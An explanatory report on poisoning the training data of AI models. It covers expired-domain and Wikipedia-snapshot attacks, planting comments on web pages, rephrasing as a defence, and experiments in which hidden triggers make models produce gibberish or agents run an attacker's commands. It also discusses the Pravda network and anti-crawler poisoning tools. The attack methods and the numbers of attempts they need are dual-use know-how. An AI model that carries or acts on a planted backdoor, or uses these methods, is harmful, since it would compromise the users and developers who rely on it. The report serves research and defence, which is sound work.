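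This attack works only if people still download the images, so Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's addresses on those domains and such addresses made up at least half of its requests there. They found more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. Their server answered every request with a "not found" error, so the researchers did not poison any of the downloads.

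The researchers also looked for signs that somebody had already done this by searching for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. In a dataset of 3.3 million images, they found one such domain, and its new owner was showing advertisements. They found no malicious case in LAION-400M either. But about 183 million of its images had changed in the nine months after its release, mostly for harmless reasons as far as they could tell, and they could inspect only a few thousand of the domains, so they could have missed a small attack.

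Dataset builders have partly fixed the problem. Six of the datasets now come with hashes, which are short codes computed from the original images and used to detect any later change. Carlini and colleagues added an option to check these hashes to the most popular download tool, but developers still have to use it. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

Split-view poisoning matters less for chatbots trained on text. FineWeb and Dolma distribute the text itself, taken from pages that Common Crawl has already stored, so someone who later buys a page's domain cannot change the copies in these datasets.

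### Edits just before the copy

The other route that Carlini and colleagues described, which they call frontrunning, affects sources such as Wikipedia that anyone can edit and that are copied on a schedule. Wikipedia's volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, so a false edit made at a random moment will probably be gone before anyone copies the page. But developers generally train on the snapshots that Wikipedia publishes for download. If a false edit is online when the snapshot process reaches the article, it stays in that snapshot even if a volunteer removes it a minute later.

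In 2022, the process that made Wikipedia's snapshots went through the articles in a fixed order, at a steady speed and on a public timetable. Researchers could therefore use one snapshot to predict when the next would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. This timing matters because planted text has to be added before the snapshot reaches the article, but late enough that volunteers don't remove it first. In 18 months of Wikipedia's edit history, about 32% of corrections came more than an hour after the edit they undid.

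From these figures, and without making any edits themselves, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of the English Wikipedia. Where they did not know exactly when the process had copied an article, they deliberately kept the estimate cautious by counting an edit as a success only if it would have worked at both the earliest and the latest possible time.

The 6.5% figure, which the NSA guidance repeats, is the average chance that a well-timed edit to a single article would end up in the snapshot. An attacker would have to vandalise every article within about a day to poison 6.5% of the encyclopedia, and Carlini and colleagues accept that Wikipedia's limits on editing would prevent this. The threat is more realistic from someone who targets only a few articles and is willing to try again at the next snapshot.

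Smaller languages are often more exposed to poisoning. Of 35 non-English Wikipedias the researchers examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the highest estimate was 25.3%. A smaller encyclopedia takes less time to copy, so the timing is easier to predict. Training sets for these languages also tend to depend more on Wikipedia because less other text is available.

Carlini and colleagues recommended copying the articles in random order, or delaying each snapshot so that trusted volunteers could correct it before release. The Wikimedia Foundation has since changed its snapshots, apparently for other reasons. In January 2026 it cut them from two a month to one and published a new kind of export, which it described as more stable, according to an engineering ticket from Wikimedia (2026). Wikimedia's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* explains that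 the new system builds its files from a stored table of page history. An attacker now gets half as many chances, but neither ticket mentions a random order or a delay for corrections. The old system also still produces the file containing only current articles and related pages, which is the natural choice for training.

Wikipedia is a much smaller part of training data than it used to be. It supplied more than 75% of the words in the training set for BERT, a language model from 2018, but makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Nearly all the other documents come from ordinary web pages, which are harder to protect, according to the NSA guidance, because they have no trusted editors to catch a malicious change and no agreed original to compare them with. The agencies took this point from Carlini and colleagues, so the guidance is not independent evidence for it.

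### Comments on ordinary pages

Graf and colleagues, who measured what happens to comments in the Dolma 3 pipeline, asked whether an attacker could poison a corpus through the rest of the web. Their hypothetical attacker uses software to post comments automatically, has no contact with the AI developer, and does not know which pages a crawler will fetch. The attacker might want future models to repeat a claim or recommend a product, as Beanmaster's marketers do, or might simply want to damage the models. The idea comes from online propaganda campaigns, in which automated accounts spread a message across many sites, but here the messages are meant for crawlers to collect.

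Their method, which they call HALFLIFE, estimates the chance that text planted on a page ends up in the finished training set. It multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

Graf and colleagues measured each probability only on pages that had passed the previous stage, so the probabilities can be multiplied. For Dolma 3, their results give 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%.

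To get n poisoned documents into the training set, an attacker would have to try about n/0.0013 pages. Graf and colleagues use 250 as an example, because Alexandra Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that 250 poisoned documents could plant a hidden behaviour in models of several sizes. This requires roughly 190,000 attempts:

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Pages the attacker tries | – | 187,000 |
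| Page has a comment system | 3.4% | 6,360 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 4,570 |
| Page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 1,320 |
| Page passes the language filter | 40.4% | 530 |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 250 |

Most of the 187,000 attempts end at a page with nowhere to comment, so the attacker would post only about 6,400 comments, which is not many for a spammer. Graf and colleagues allow for a lower inclusion rate than they measured and estimate the number of pages at between 100,000 and a million, which they consider feasible with automated commenting.

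They also point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents is more than all of Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3. This comparison makes the attack sound larger than it is likely to be. To reach 0.13%, an attacker would have to comment on every page in the crawl that has a comment system, or about 75 million pages in a crawl of 2.2 billion.

Whether a planted comment gets through the filters seems to depend mostly on the page around it. The comments in the test averaged about 38 words, and the filters accept or reject whole pages. This would explain why pages with their original comments passed about as often as pages with planted ones. It would also explain why the survival rate did not improve significantly in another experiment, where Graf and colleagues had a language model repeatedly revise planted comments using feedback on which earlier versions had passed.

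Even a plainly false comment could pass the quality classifier. A page with a comment that gravity does not exist in Australia scored about 300 times the threshold for its topic.

Removing duplicates made no difference either, because the tool Graf and colleagues used compares whole documents, and two different articles with the same comment are still different documents. The first version of Dolma also removed repeated paragraphs, which could catch a comment pasted word for word across thousands of blogs but would miss the same claim in different words.

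### Why advertisements fail

Graf and colleagues applied the same method to advertisements and found that planting text through them fails at the second stage. Advertisements look easier to use because anyone can buy space through an automated advertising network, which places the advertisement on thousands of sites whose owners never approve it individually.

When a server sends a page, the space for an advertisement is usually empty. A script in the reader's browser then requests an advertisement from the network. Common Crawl saves the page without running scripts. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages from Common Crawl. About 93% were empty placeholders, and none of the slots contained a text advertisement. If Common Crawl captures none of the advertisements, the product of the three probabilities is zero, however many the attacker buys.

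Some crawlers do run scripts, so the researchers fetched 10,000 of the pages again with a browser that ran them. Most of the slots now filled, but about three-quarters of them held a frame, which is a separate document from another site that the browser keeps apart from the page's own text. Another 5.6% contained text, but the researchers read it and found only topic suggestions from Google and stray code, none of it from an advertiser.

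The result covers only advertisements from automated networks. Graf and colleagues left out sponsored articles and advertisements that a publisher's own server inserts. Those may well be part of the page's text, in which case a crawler would save them. But they are harder to place in bulk because the publisher controls what appears.

### What rewriting removes

Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages before training on them, as NVIDIA and Arcee's data supplier did. Graf and colleagues tested whether this removes planted text. They took pages that had already passed the filters, planted one of four kinds of text in each, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rephrase the pages paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. There were between 257 and 310 pages for each kind:

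| Planted text | What the researchers looked for | Share of pages that kept it |
|---|---|---|
| A cue followed by random characters | the cue and the garbled text | 1.2% |
| A cue followed by a repeat of the question | the exact repetition | 1.0% |
| A cue followed by a harmful answer | the cue | 6.7% |
| A claim that one product or company is better than another | the claim | 65.3% |

Rephrasing removed nearly all the strange strings, as expected from a model instructed to write good English. It kept most of the ordinary claims, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning. The harmful answers remained on 70% of pages, but usually without the cue. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only in response to a certain cue, so it cannot work as intended if the cue never appears in the training data.

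Rephrasing therefore protects much better against backdoors than against ordinary falsehoods. If a developer rephrased every page, an attacker who wanted 250 documents that still contained the cue would need about 2.8 million attempts at the 6.7% rate, up from 187,000. For the comment about Beanmaster, a plain claim in plain English, the attacker would need only about 290,000.

Few developers rephrase everything. Rephrased web text made up about a third of Arcee's mix, for example. If a developer keeps the original page alongside the rephrased version, the planted text stays in the training set. The test used only one model and one prompt, so a model prompted to leave out doubtful claims might do better.

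### How far to trust the estimate

The figure of 0.13% depends on several conditions that Graf and colleagues did not test on the live web. Doing so would have been wrong, because it meant posting thousands of false comments on other people's sites. Besides working on stored pages, they set up their own WordPress sites, posted comments there automatically and confirmed that a crawler would save the text. WordPress is a sensible choice because it runs about 85% of the pages with comments. But a new test site has no owner who reads the comments, and probably has less protection against spam than a busy blog.

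Moderation could greatly raise this estimate. If site owners and spam filters removed nine out of ten planted comments before a crawler arrived, the attacker would need about 1.9 million attempts instead of 190,000. Nobody has measured what share of such comments is actually removed, though a polite recommendation for a pressure cooker is harder to recognise as spam than a link to a casino.

In a separate sample, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments (22.6%) let people post without an account. They did not adjust the 3.4% for this. If they had, the chance of inclusion would have fallen to about 0.03%, and getting 250 documents included would have taken about 820,000 attempts. That is still within their range of 100,000 to a million, though heavy moderation would raise it far above a million. Attackers can also create accounts, so 22.6% is not a firm limit.

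The estimate also leaves out the chance that a crawler returns to the page. Graf and colleagues started from pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, whereas an attacker has to comment before the next visit. Each monthly crawl fetches only a small part of the addresses in Common Crawl's database, so it may be a long time before the crawler returns to a given page. But a comment that nobody deletes could be collected in any later monthly crawl, and corpora such as FineWeb combine many crawls.

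It is also uncertain whether 250 of these documents would have the effect that Souly and colleagues found. They planted whole documents, whereas a short comment is a small part of someone else's page. Graf and colleagues examined this separately by training models on planted comments.

Companies with private pipelines may get very different results. A developer that removes all comments before training would exclude every planted comment, but would also lose the useful ones. Another might filter less strictly than the Allen Institute does, and outsiders could not tell. The Dolma 3 tools also keep only English pages. Graf and colleagues suspect that poisoning is easier in languages with little text online, where the same number of comments would make up a larger share of the text, but they did not test this.

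There is better evidence that other filtering pipelines share Dolma 3's weakness. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran text through the public curation pipelines of FineWeb, C4 and DCLM, and code through the pipeline for StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models. They included examples from three published poisoning attacks, each paired with its clean original, and the poisoned versions passed at rates close to those of the originals. They concluded that these pipelines select documents by format and do not check whether the content is correct.

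Zhang and colleagues also found real examples in Common Crawl, which had stored hundreds of pages of false or meaningless text from tools that site owners use against AI crawlers. One such page had reached FineWeb. Those owners were publishing on their own sites, so they had no moderator to get past. The evidence about comments planted on other people's sites still comes from simulation.

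## What poisoned data does to a model

A comment in a training set helps Beanmaster's marketers only if it changes the model and the change lasts through post-training.

The most studied effect is a backdoor, a behavior that appears when the input contains a cue called the trigger. A chatbot with a backdoor might give sensible cooking advice but produce nonsense whenever a question contains a phrase that the attacker chose. Poisoning can also bias a chatbot toward a claim or product without a trigger, so that it recommends a Beanmaster to anyone who asks about pressure cookers. Enough bad text can make a model worse overall at predicting ordinary text.

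Marketers would want to shift the model's preferences, since shoppers won't type the secret phrase that triggers a backdoor. A backdoor is more useful to a saboteur or criminal who needs the model to behave normally until it is triggered.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Developers test a model by giving it thousands of questions and tasks and checking the results. If none of them contains the trigger, a model with a backdoor does as well as one without. If the trigger is a three-word phrase from a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 125 trillion possibilities, and a tester who tried a million a second would need about four years to try them all. A planted preference is easier to find because a tester only has to ask about pressure cookers, but the tester still has to think of that topic.

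To measure how well a backdoor can be hidden, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, poisoned models so that a trigger would make them produce gibberish. (A different Zhang and colleagues ran poisoned text through public filtering pipelines.) The finished chatbots produced gibberish in up to 100% of replies when the trigger was present. When it was absent, the researchers could not distinguish the chatbots' replies from those of clean models by their fluency.

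The same group tested which planted behaviours survive post-training. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, and replaced 0.1% of the text with poison. Then they post-trained the models on clean examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The gibberish backdoor survived. So did a backdoor that made the model repeat its prompt, which could expose private instructions.

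Planted beliefs survived too. The researchers used 50 pairs of products and 50 factual comparisons, and the finished models were biased towards the planted answers even on questions that were not in the poison. One 7-billion-parameter model generated the claim that Texas was slightly smaller than California. But a backdoor meant to make models comply with harmful requests did not measurably survive. Its trigger often made the models ramble but did not make them reliably more dangerous than clean ones.

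### The experiment with 250 documents

At a poison rate of 0.1%, a training set of 100 billion tokens would contain 100 million poisoned tokens, and the 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for V4-Pro would contain 33 billion. If attackers needed a fixed share of the data, larger models would be much harder to poison.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, as the Chinchilla rule recommends, so the smallest model trained on about 12 billion tokens and the largest on about 260 billion. Whatever the model's size, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through its training text.

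The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. This made eight combinations of model size and data, or 24 with the three amounts of poison. They trained 72 models in all, using three seeds (the numbers that set the random choices in training) for each of the 24 combinations to see how much the results depended on luck.

The poison was again meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers detected gibberish by measuring perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 100 means, loosely, that each token was as hard to guess as one picked from 100 equally likely options. The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. A rise of more than 50 with the trigger meant noticeable gibberish.

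With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest model's data was tiny:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 = 0.00016%

The same 420,000 tokens made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data. The attack worked in both models, even though the share of poisoned data differed by a factor of more than 20.

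Earlier results from Zhang, Rando and colleagues are roughly consistent with those from Souly's group. Zhang and Rando's gibberish backdoor still worked when 0.001% of the training data, or a million tokens, was poisoned, but it did not clearly work at a tenth of that rate. Souly's group found that the minimum needed for a backdoor to work was somewhere between 168,000 tokens (100 documents) and 420,000 tokens.

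### Whether the number or the share matters

Souly and colleagues got similar results with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and much less on how much clean text lay between them.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small dataset. When the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, between 50 and 90 poisoned ones were enough for the language switch to succeed more than 80% of the time.

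One explanation is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may make up for the extra clean text. Ordinary text also almost never contains the trigger, which probably helps the attacker because little in the training data contradicts the poison. By contrast, the web is full of honest reviews that contradict a false belief about pressure cookers. More clean text brings more of those reviews, so the share of poison may matter more for beliefs than for backdoors.

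Later fine-tuning experiments suggest that the required number depends on the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to plant a hidden action in a 4-billion-parameter agent. No attempt with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, and 750 was too few even when they made up 49% of the data. Success became common at around 1,000. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), by contrast, the success of a different fine-tuning attack depended on the percentage of poisoned examples. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one simple behaviour and may not hold for others.

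General damage does depend on the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matching pairs of models, one clean and one poisoned, and measured how much the poison raised perplexity on clean text. The relative increase, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the poison rate, and C and a are fitted to the results. Both C and a changed with model size and training length.

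The researchers were surprised that the exponent a was not a whole number. A well-trained clean model is like a ball at the bottom of a smooth valley. A little poison pushes the ball sideways by a distance proportional to ε, and near the bottom its height rises with the square of that distance, so the damage should grow as ε². Halder and colleagues proved that a fractional exponent requires some break in this smoothness, and proposed that it comes from rare, extreme examples that carry much of the useful information.

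In a simplified problem that can be solved exactly, the exponent relating damage to the poison rate depends on how much data there is for each parameter. For one plausible frequency of extreme examples, it is 4/3 when data is plentiful and 0.6 when it is not. Cutting the poison rate to a tenth would reduce the damage a hundredfold under the smooth theory, about 21-fold with an exponent of 4/3, and only about fourfold with an exponent of 0.6. If something like the last case holds for language models, filtering out most of the poison would help less than expected. Even so, 250 documents among trillions of tokens would be far too few to make a model noticeably worse overall.

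### Backdoors in agents

An agent that runs commands could do more harm than a model that outputs gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a backdoor that would make an agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice on the user's computer. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb with a poison rate of 0.1%. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands.

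They tested two kinds of trigger. One could occur naturally in a user's own request, while an attacker would have to place the other somewhere the agent would read it. The researchers gave each agent about 1,000 test requests, tried each request 32 times, and counted a success if the agent issued the attacker's command at least once:

| Parameters | Trigger that can occur naturally | Trigger that the attacker must place |
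|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Hu and colleagues counted an attack on a request as successful if it worked at least once in 32 tries, because an attacker may get many chances and need only one to work. The chance of success on a single try was lower. For the largest agent, it was 50.9% with the natural trigger and 1.8% with the placed one. If every request had carried the same 1.8% risk, the attack would have worked at least once in 32 tries on about 44% of them. The actual figure of 10.5% means successes were concentrated in a minority of requests.

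The figures in the table are averages over three seeds, and some results varied widely between seeds. For the agent with 1.7 billion parameters and the natural trigger, the results ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

Post-training did not remove the backdoor and even seems to have activated it. Right after pretraining, the largest model issued the command in only 30.2% of cases with the natural trigger, probably because it had not yet learned to work as an agent. The rate rose to 92.0% after training on example answers, and was 91.3% after training on people's preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

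Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on standard tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. When the finished agents received similar requests without the trigger, they issued the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of tries.

### Could a few hundred pages compromise a leading model?

The result with 250 documents seems to imply that a few hundred web pages could compromise a leading model. That conclusion rests on five claims:

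1. An attacker can get a few hundred poisoned documents into the training set.
2. The number needed stays about the same for the largest models.
3. A dangerous behaviour needs no more documents than gibberish does.
4. The behaviour survives post-training.
5. The trigger reaches the finished model, and no other safeguard stops the result.

Getting the documents into the training data looks feasible, though Graf and colleagues estimated that it would take about 190,000 attempts, without accounting for moderators. Anthropic, whose researchers worked on the 250-document study, considers this step the attacker's main obstacle. It points out that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make that page longer.

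No published test comes near the scale of the leading models, so applying the finding to them is an extrapolation. The largest model Souly and colleagues tested had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on about 127 times as much text. In that training set, 420,000 poisoned tokens would be about 0.0000013%. The number of poisoned documents needed hardly changed as the training data grew about 20-fold, so it may well hold for larger training sets, but Anthropic itself calls this unclear.

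The main experiments by Hu and colleagues can't separate the effect of the poisoning rate from that of the amount of poison, because all three model sizes were trained on the same amount of data. A rate of 0.1% always meant 100 million tokens, or roughly 500,000 documents at the average length in their smaller tests. Larger models were more vulnerable to the same poison in the same amount of text, but in practice a larger model usually gets more clean text as well.

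A few additional runs did vary the amount of training text. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the placed trigger, the success rate was 20.8% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 40 billion tokens, and 0.8% for a model with 4 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. This might mean that the poisoned share of the training data matters for this behaviour, but each figure comes from a single run, and results varied so much between seeds in the main experiment that the difference could be due to chance.

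The claim that teaching a model a dangerous behaviour takes no more documents than teaching it to produce gibberish is the weakest of the five. Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents, in five runs with models of all three sizes, and the finished agents never issued the attacker's command. With 2,500 documents, there were 1.4% of requests for which the largest model issued it at least once in 32 tries. The high success rates came from about 500,000 documents. By Graf and colleagues' estimate, getting that many into a training set through comments would take nearly 400 million attempts. Hu and colleagues expect leading models to be at least as vulnerable as the ones they tested. If so, fewer documents might be enough, but nobody has shown this.

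The evidence on post-training is mixed. Gibberish and agent backdoors survived it in some experiments, while the backdoor for harmful requests did not. Souly and colleagues found that a short round of further training reduced their language-switching backdoor almost to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. But they knew the planted behaviour, which a real developer might not, and trained directly against it using German questions with English answers. They state that they have not demonstrated a complete attack, from poisoned data to a finished model.

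Even a surviving backdoor activates only when the model encounters its trigger. An attacker may have to put the trigger on a page that the agent will visit, unless it occurs naturally in the user's work. In either case, the agent's operator may require a person to approve risky commands.

Each of the five claims has some evidence, but no single published experiment supports all five. A few hundred documents can plant a backdoor that makes a pretrained model of moderate size output gibberish. Nobody has yet shown that so few documents can make a finished model of any size do something dangerous.

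### Do larger models keep more of the poison?

Graf and colleagues also trained models, but their results suggest the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found. They planted a preference for one company over another in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using three pairs: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. After pretraining, they measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the attacker's preferred company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Then they fine-tuned the models on clean conversations and measured again.

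At a poison rate of 0.1%, the preference was about equally strong in all the models after pretraining, at 19 to 21 percentage points above a clean model's score. After fine-tuning, the smallest model kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points (about 40%), while the largest kept 2.6 of its 19.0 (about 14%). For text without question-and-answer labels, the format most like an ordinary comment, the effect had practically disappeared in the two largest models. The test used only 20 questions for each pair of companies, so differences of two or three points may not mean much, but the overall decline is clear.

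A backdoor may survive post-training more easily than a preference because clean post-training data doesn't contain the trigger. But that data may contain many balanced answers to questions about which product is better, and a larger model may learn that general style faster. Training on agent tasks can also strengthen a command backdoor by teaching the model the skill the backdoor needs. A larger model learns that skill better, so it also gets better at carrying out the attacker's command.

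The experiments also differed in their data. Graf and colleagues gave every model about 40 tokens of text per parameter, so larger models got more text. Hu and colleagues gave every model 100 billion tokens, or about 167 per parameter for the smallest and 25 for the largest. Graf and colleagues also used only 40 short texts for each pair of companies, so they had to repeat each one roughly a thousand times or more to reach a rate of 0.1%. A model could learn those wordings without forming a lasting preference. Hu and colleagues used a much more varied set of documents.

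The disagreement probably doesn't come from how success was measured. Hu and colleagues counted any success in 32 tries, which exaggerates how often an agent misbehaves. But the success rate on a single try also rose with size, from 0.7% to 10.9% to 50.9% with the natural trigger.

Planted preferences do not always fade in larger models, either. In experiments by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, they survived post-training in models with up to 7 billion parameters, more than five times the size of Graf and colleagues' largest. Testing whether the type of behaviour is what matters would require planting a preference and a backdoor in the same models, with equally varied text and the same post-training. Until then, it is not safe to assume that larger models are generally more vulnerable, or that they generally lose planted behaviour.

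### The Pravda network

Someone may already be trying to influence AI models on a large scale. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes the Pravda network as a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. According to a report excerpted in the AI Incident Database, the network targets 49 countries in dozens of languages and published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The American Sunlight Project, the nonprofit that produced the article count, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers. This tactic has become known as "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model).

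NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims spread by a Moscow-based "news" network. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. They also quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told a conference of Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI".

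Sadeghi and Blachez wrote mainly about "retrieved data" and search results. A chatbot that searches the web can repeat a Pravda article even if its developer never trained it on anything from the network. Many readers still took Sadeghi and Blachez's work as proof of data poisoning. Meduza, for example, ran the headline *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025).

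*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed article in a Harvard journal, tested the grooming claim with a smaller audit. On 22 April 2025, researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, using four separate sessions of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, and just four of those used the site to support a falsehood.

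The 34 citations came almost entirely from very specific questions that closely matched Pravda stories, such as claims about particular biological laboratories. The researchers attribute them to data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources have published little about, so a search turns up mostly unreliable ones. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions or its scoring rules, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that identified a claim as disinformation.

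The two percentages are hard to compare. Three of the researchers' 13 questions were about well-known falsehoods that the press had already debunked, and these should be easier for a chatbot. The researchers also ran their test nearly seven weeks after NewsGuard's report, which gave the companies time to respond. They acknowledge that their audit was small and could not rule out other explanations, such as chatbots inventing false answers.

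The network can still do harm by exploiting a data void. If nobody else has written about a laboratory in Armenia, a propagandist can deliberately fill the gap with a story, and a chatbot may then repeat it to the few people who ask. But the criticism shows that this can happen without any change to the model, and that most users are unlikely to see it.

Neither audit separated the effects of training from those of retrieval. A chatbot that repeats a false story first published yesterday must have retrieved it, since the model's training ended earlier. For an older story, a tester could turn off web search and ask again. If the model still repeated the claim, it might have learned it in training, but not necessarily from the Pravda network, which mostly copies material from other sites.

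The network is large enough that some of its text has probably reached training sets. If its articles from 2024 averaged 500 tokens, they would contain 1.8 billion tokens, or about 0.005% of a training set the size of V4-Pro's. Filtering and deduplication would reduce this share, and the remaining text would be spread over many different claims. Graf and colleagues found measurable effects at lower rates than this, but the poisoned data for each of their models promoted a single preference.

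There appears to be no confirmed public case of anyone deliberately changing a deployed model by poisoning its pretraining data. This is weak reassurance, because a good backdoor stays hidden until someone uses the trigger, and outsiders cannot search the training data of most leading models. The Pravda network is the best-known suspected attempt, but the evidence so far connects it to what chatbots retrieve, not to what they learned in training.

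## Site owners who feed crawlers false text

A site that recognises a crawler can send it something other than the real page instead of blocking it. Some owners now send material meant to waste the crawler's time or damage models trained on it. The tools for doing this differ a good deal in what they do and whom they can hurt, though people often call them all poisoning.

### Wasting a crawler's time

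A tarpit traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. If the cook installed one, a crawler might get a page with thirty links, each leading to another generated page with thirty more links. A crawler that followed every link would never finish and might never reach the bean post.

A programmer using the name Aaron B released Nepenthes, the best-known tarpit, in January 2025 after hearing that AI crawlers had hit some sites a million times or more in a day, according to 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots*. Nepenthes sends its pages slowly to keep the crawler waiting and limit the load on the owner's server. It always generates the same page for the same address, so the maze looks like a collection of ordinary files, according to OSnews' *Nepenthes a dangerous tarpit to trap LLM crawlers*. Owners can also fill the pages with text from a Markov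 chain, a simple program that chooses each word from those that followed the previous ones in some sample text. This text reads normally for a few words at a time but makes no sense as a whole.

Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth sends suspected scrapers pages that a language model wrote in advance. *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) explains that Cloudflare does this instead of simply blocking scrapers because blocking alerts their operators to try something else. The pages contain real scientific facts unrelated to the site, because Cloudflare did not want to spread misinformation. Human readers can't see the links to these pages, so any visitor who goes four links deep is almost certainly a bot, and Cloudflare uses these visits to identify new scrapers.

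Crawlers do fall into such mazes. *Feeding the Crawlers* (Silvers, 2026) describes an experiment in which the website of an invented company generated pages without limit and without slowing anyone down. The site served a billion requests in five months, including 248 million from a crawler that Silvers attributes to Alibaba's Qwen, 151 million from OpenAI's GPTBot and 63 million from Anthropic's ClaudeBot.

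It is unclear whether Silvers or the crawlers' operators lost more. Traffic peaked at about 1,500 requests a second, Alibaba's crawler once overwhelmed the server, and Silvers relied on donated computing and bandwidth. A slow tarpit like Nepenthes uses fewer of its owner's resources, but a large crawler keeps fetching pages from many other sites while it waits. Its operator can also cap the number of pages it takes from one site. At least one crawler has reportedly already escaped a tarpit, according to United Nations University's *Beyond robot.txt modern anti-crawler mechanisms*.

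### Altering pictures

Suppose an illustrator painted a watercolour of a bean plant for the cook's post. Someone could collect the illustrator's pictures from the web and fine-tune an image generator on them to make new ones in the same style.

Glaze is a tool meant to prevent this. The illustrator runs the picture through it before posting. It makes small changes to the pixels that people barely notice but that shift how a model represents the style, perhaps from watercolour towards oil painting. *Glaze* (2023), the paper that introduced the tool, explains that a model trained on such pictures learns the wrong style, so the copier's requests produce recognisably different pictures.

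Nightshade, from the same research group, changes what a model learns about a picture's subject. A model might interpret the bean plant as a bicycle. If enough such pictures enter the training data, anyone who asks the model for a bean plant may get a bicycle. Unlike Glaze, which affects people who try to copy one artist, Nightshade can affect every user of the model. In laboratory tests, fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt the output for a prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator.

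With both tools, the artist gets only one chance, because a copier can save the picture once it is online and wait for better software to remove the changes. LightShed, for example, estimates the pattern that a protection tool added and subtracts it from the picture. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes an evaluation of LightShed on pictures altered by Glaze, by Nightshade and by both in turn.

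Copiers may not need a special tool to remove these protections. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave protected pictures to ordinary image-editing models with prompts such as "Denoise the image". This removed the protection in tests of six schemes, including Mist, which has the same purpose as Glaze. It worked better than the specialised attacks they compared it with, and more capable models did better. The same models also removed new protections that the researchers had designed to resist this treatment.

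An artist who has been singled out is the worst off, because cleaning a few dozen altered pictures takes little effort. Cleaning billions of pictures would be more expensive for a developer. It might instead use a detector to discard the altered ones, which would satisfy an artist who only wanted to stay out of the training set.

### Errors on purpose

Poison Fountain, which launched in January 2026, supplies text and code that read normally but contain deliberate errors. Site owners set their servers to pass crawlers' requests to the service, which generates a new document each time. One sports report describes a game played by the Fort Worth Astros, a team that does not exist. Miasma, a separate program, puts Poison Fountain's text on the pages of a tarpit's maze.

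Poison Fountain aims to do more than protect websites. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the project's site, which calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species and says, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An unnamed insider called the service a weapon and said the project's members worked for major American AI companies.

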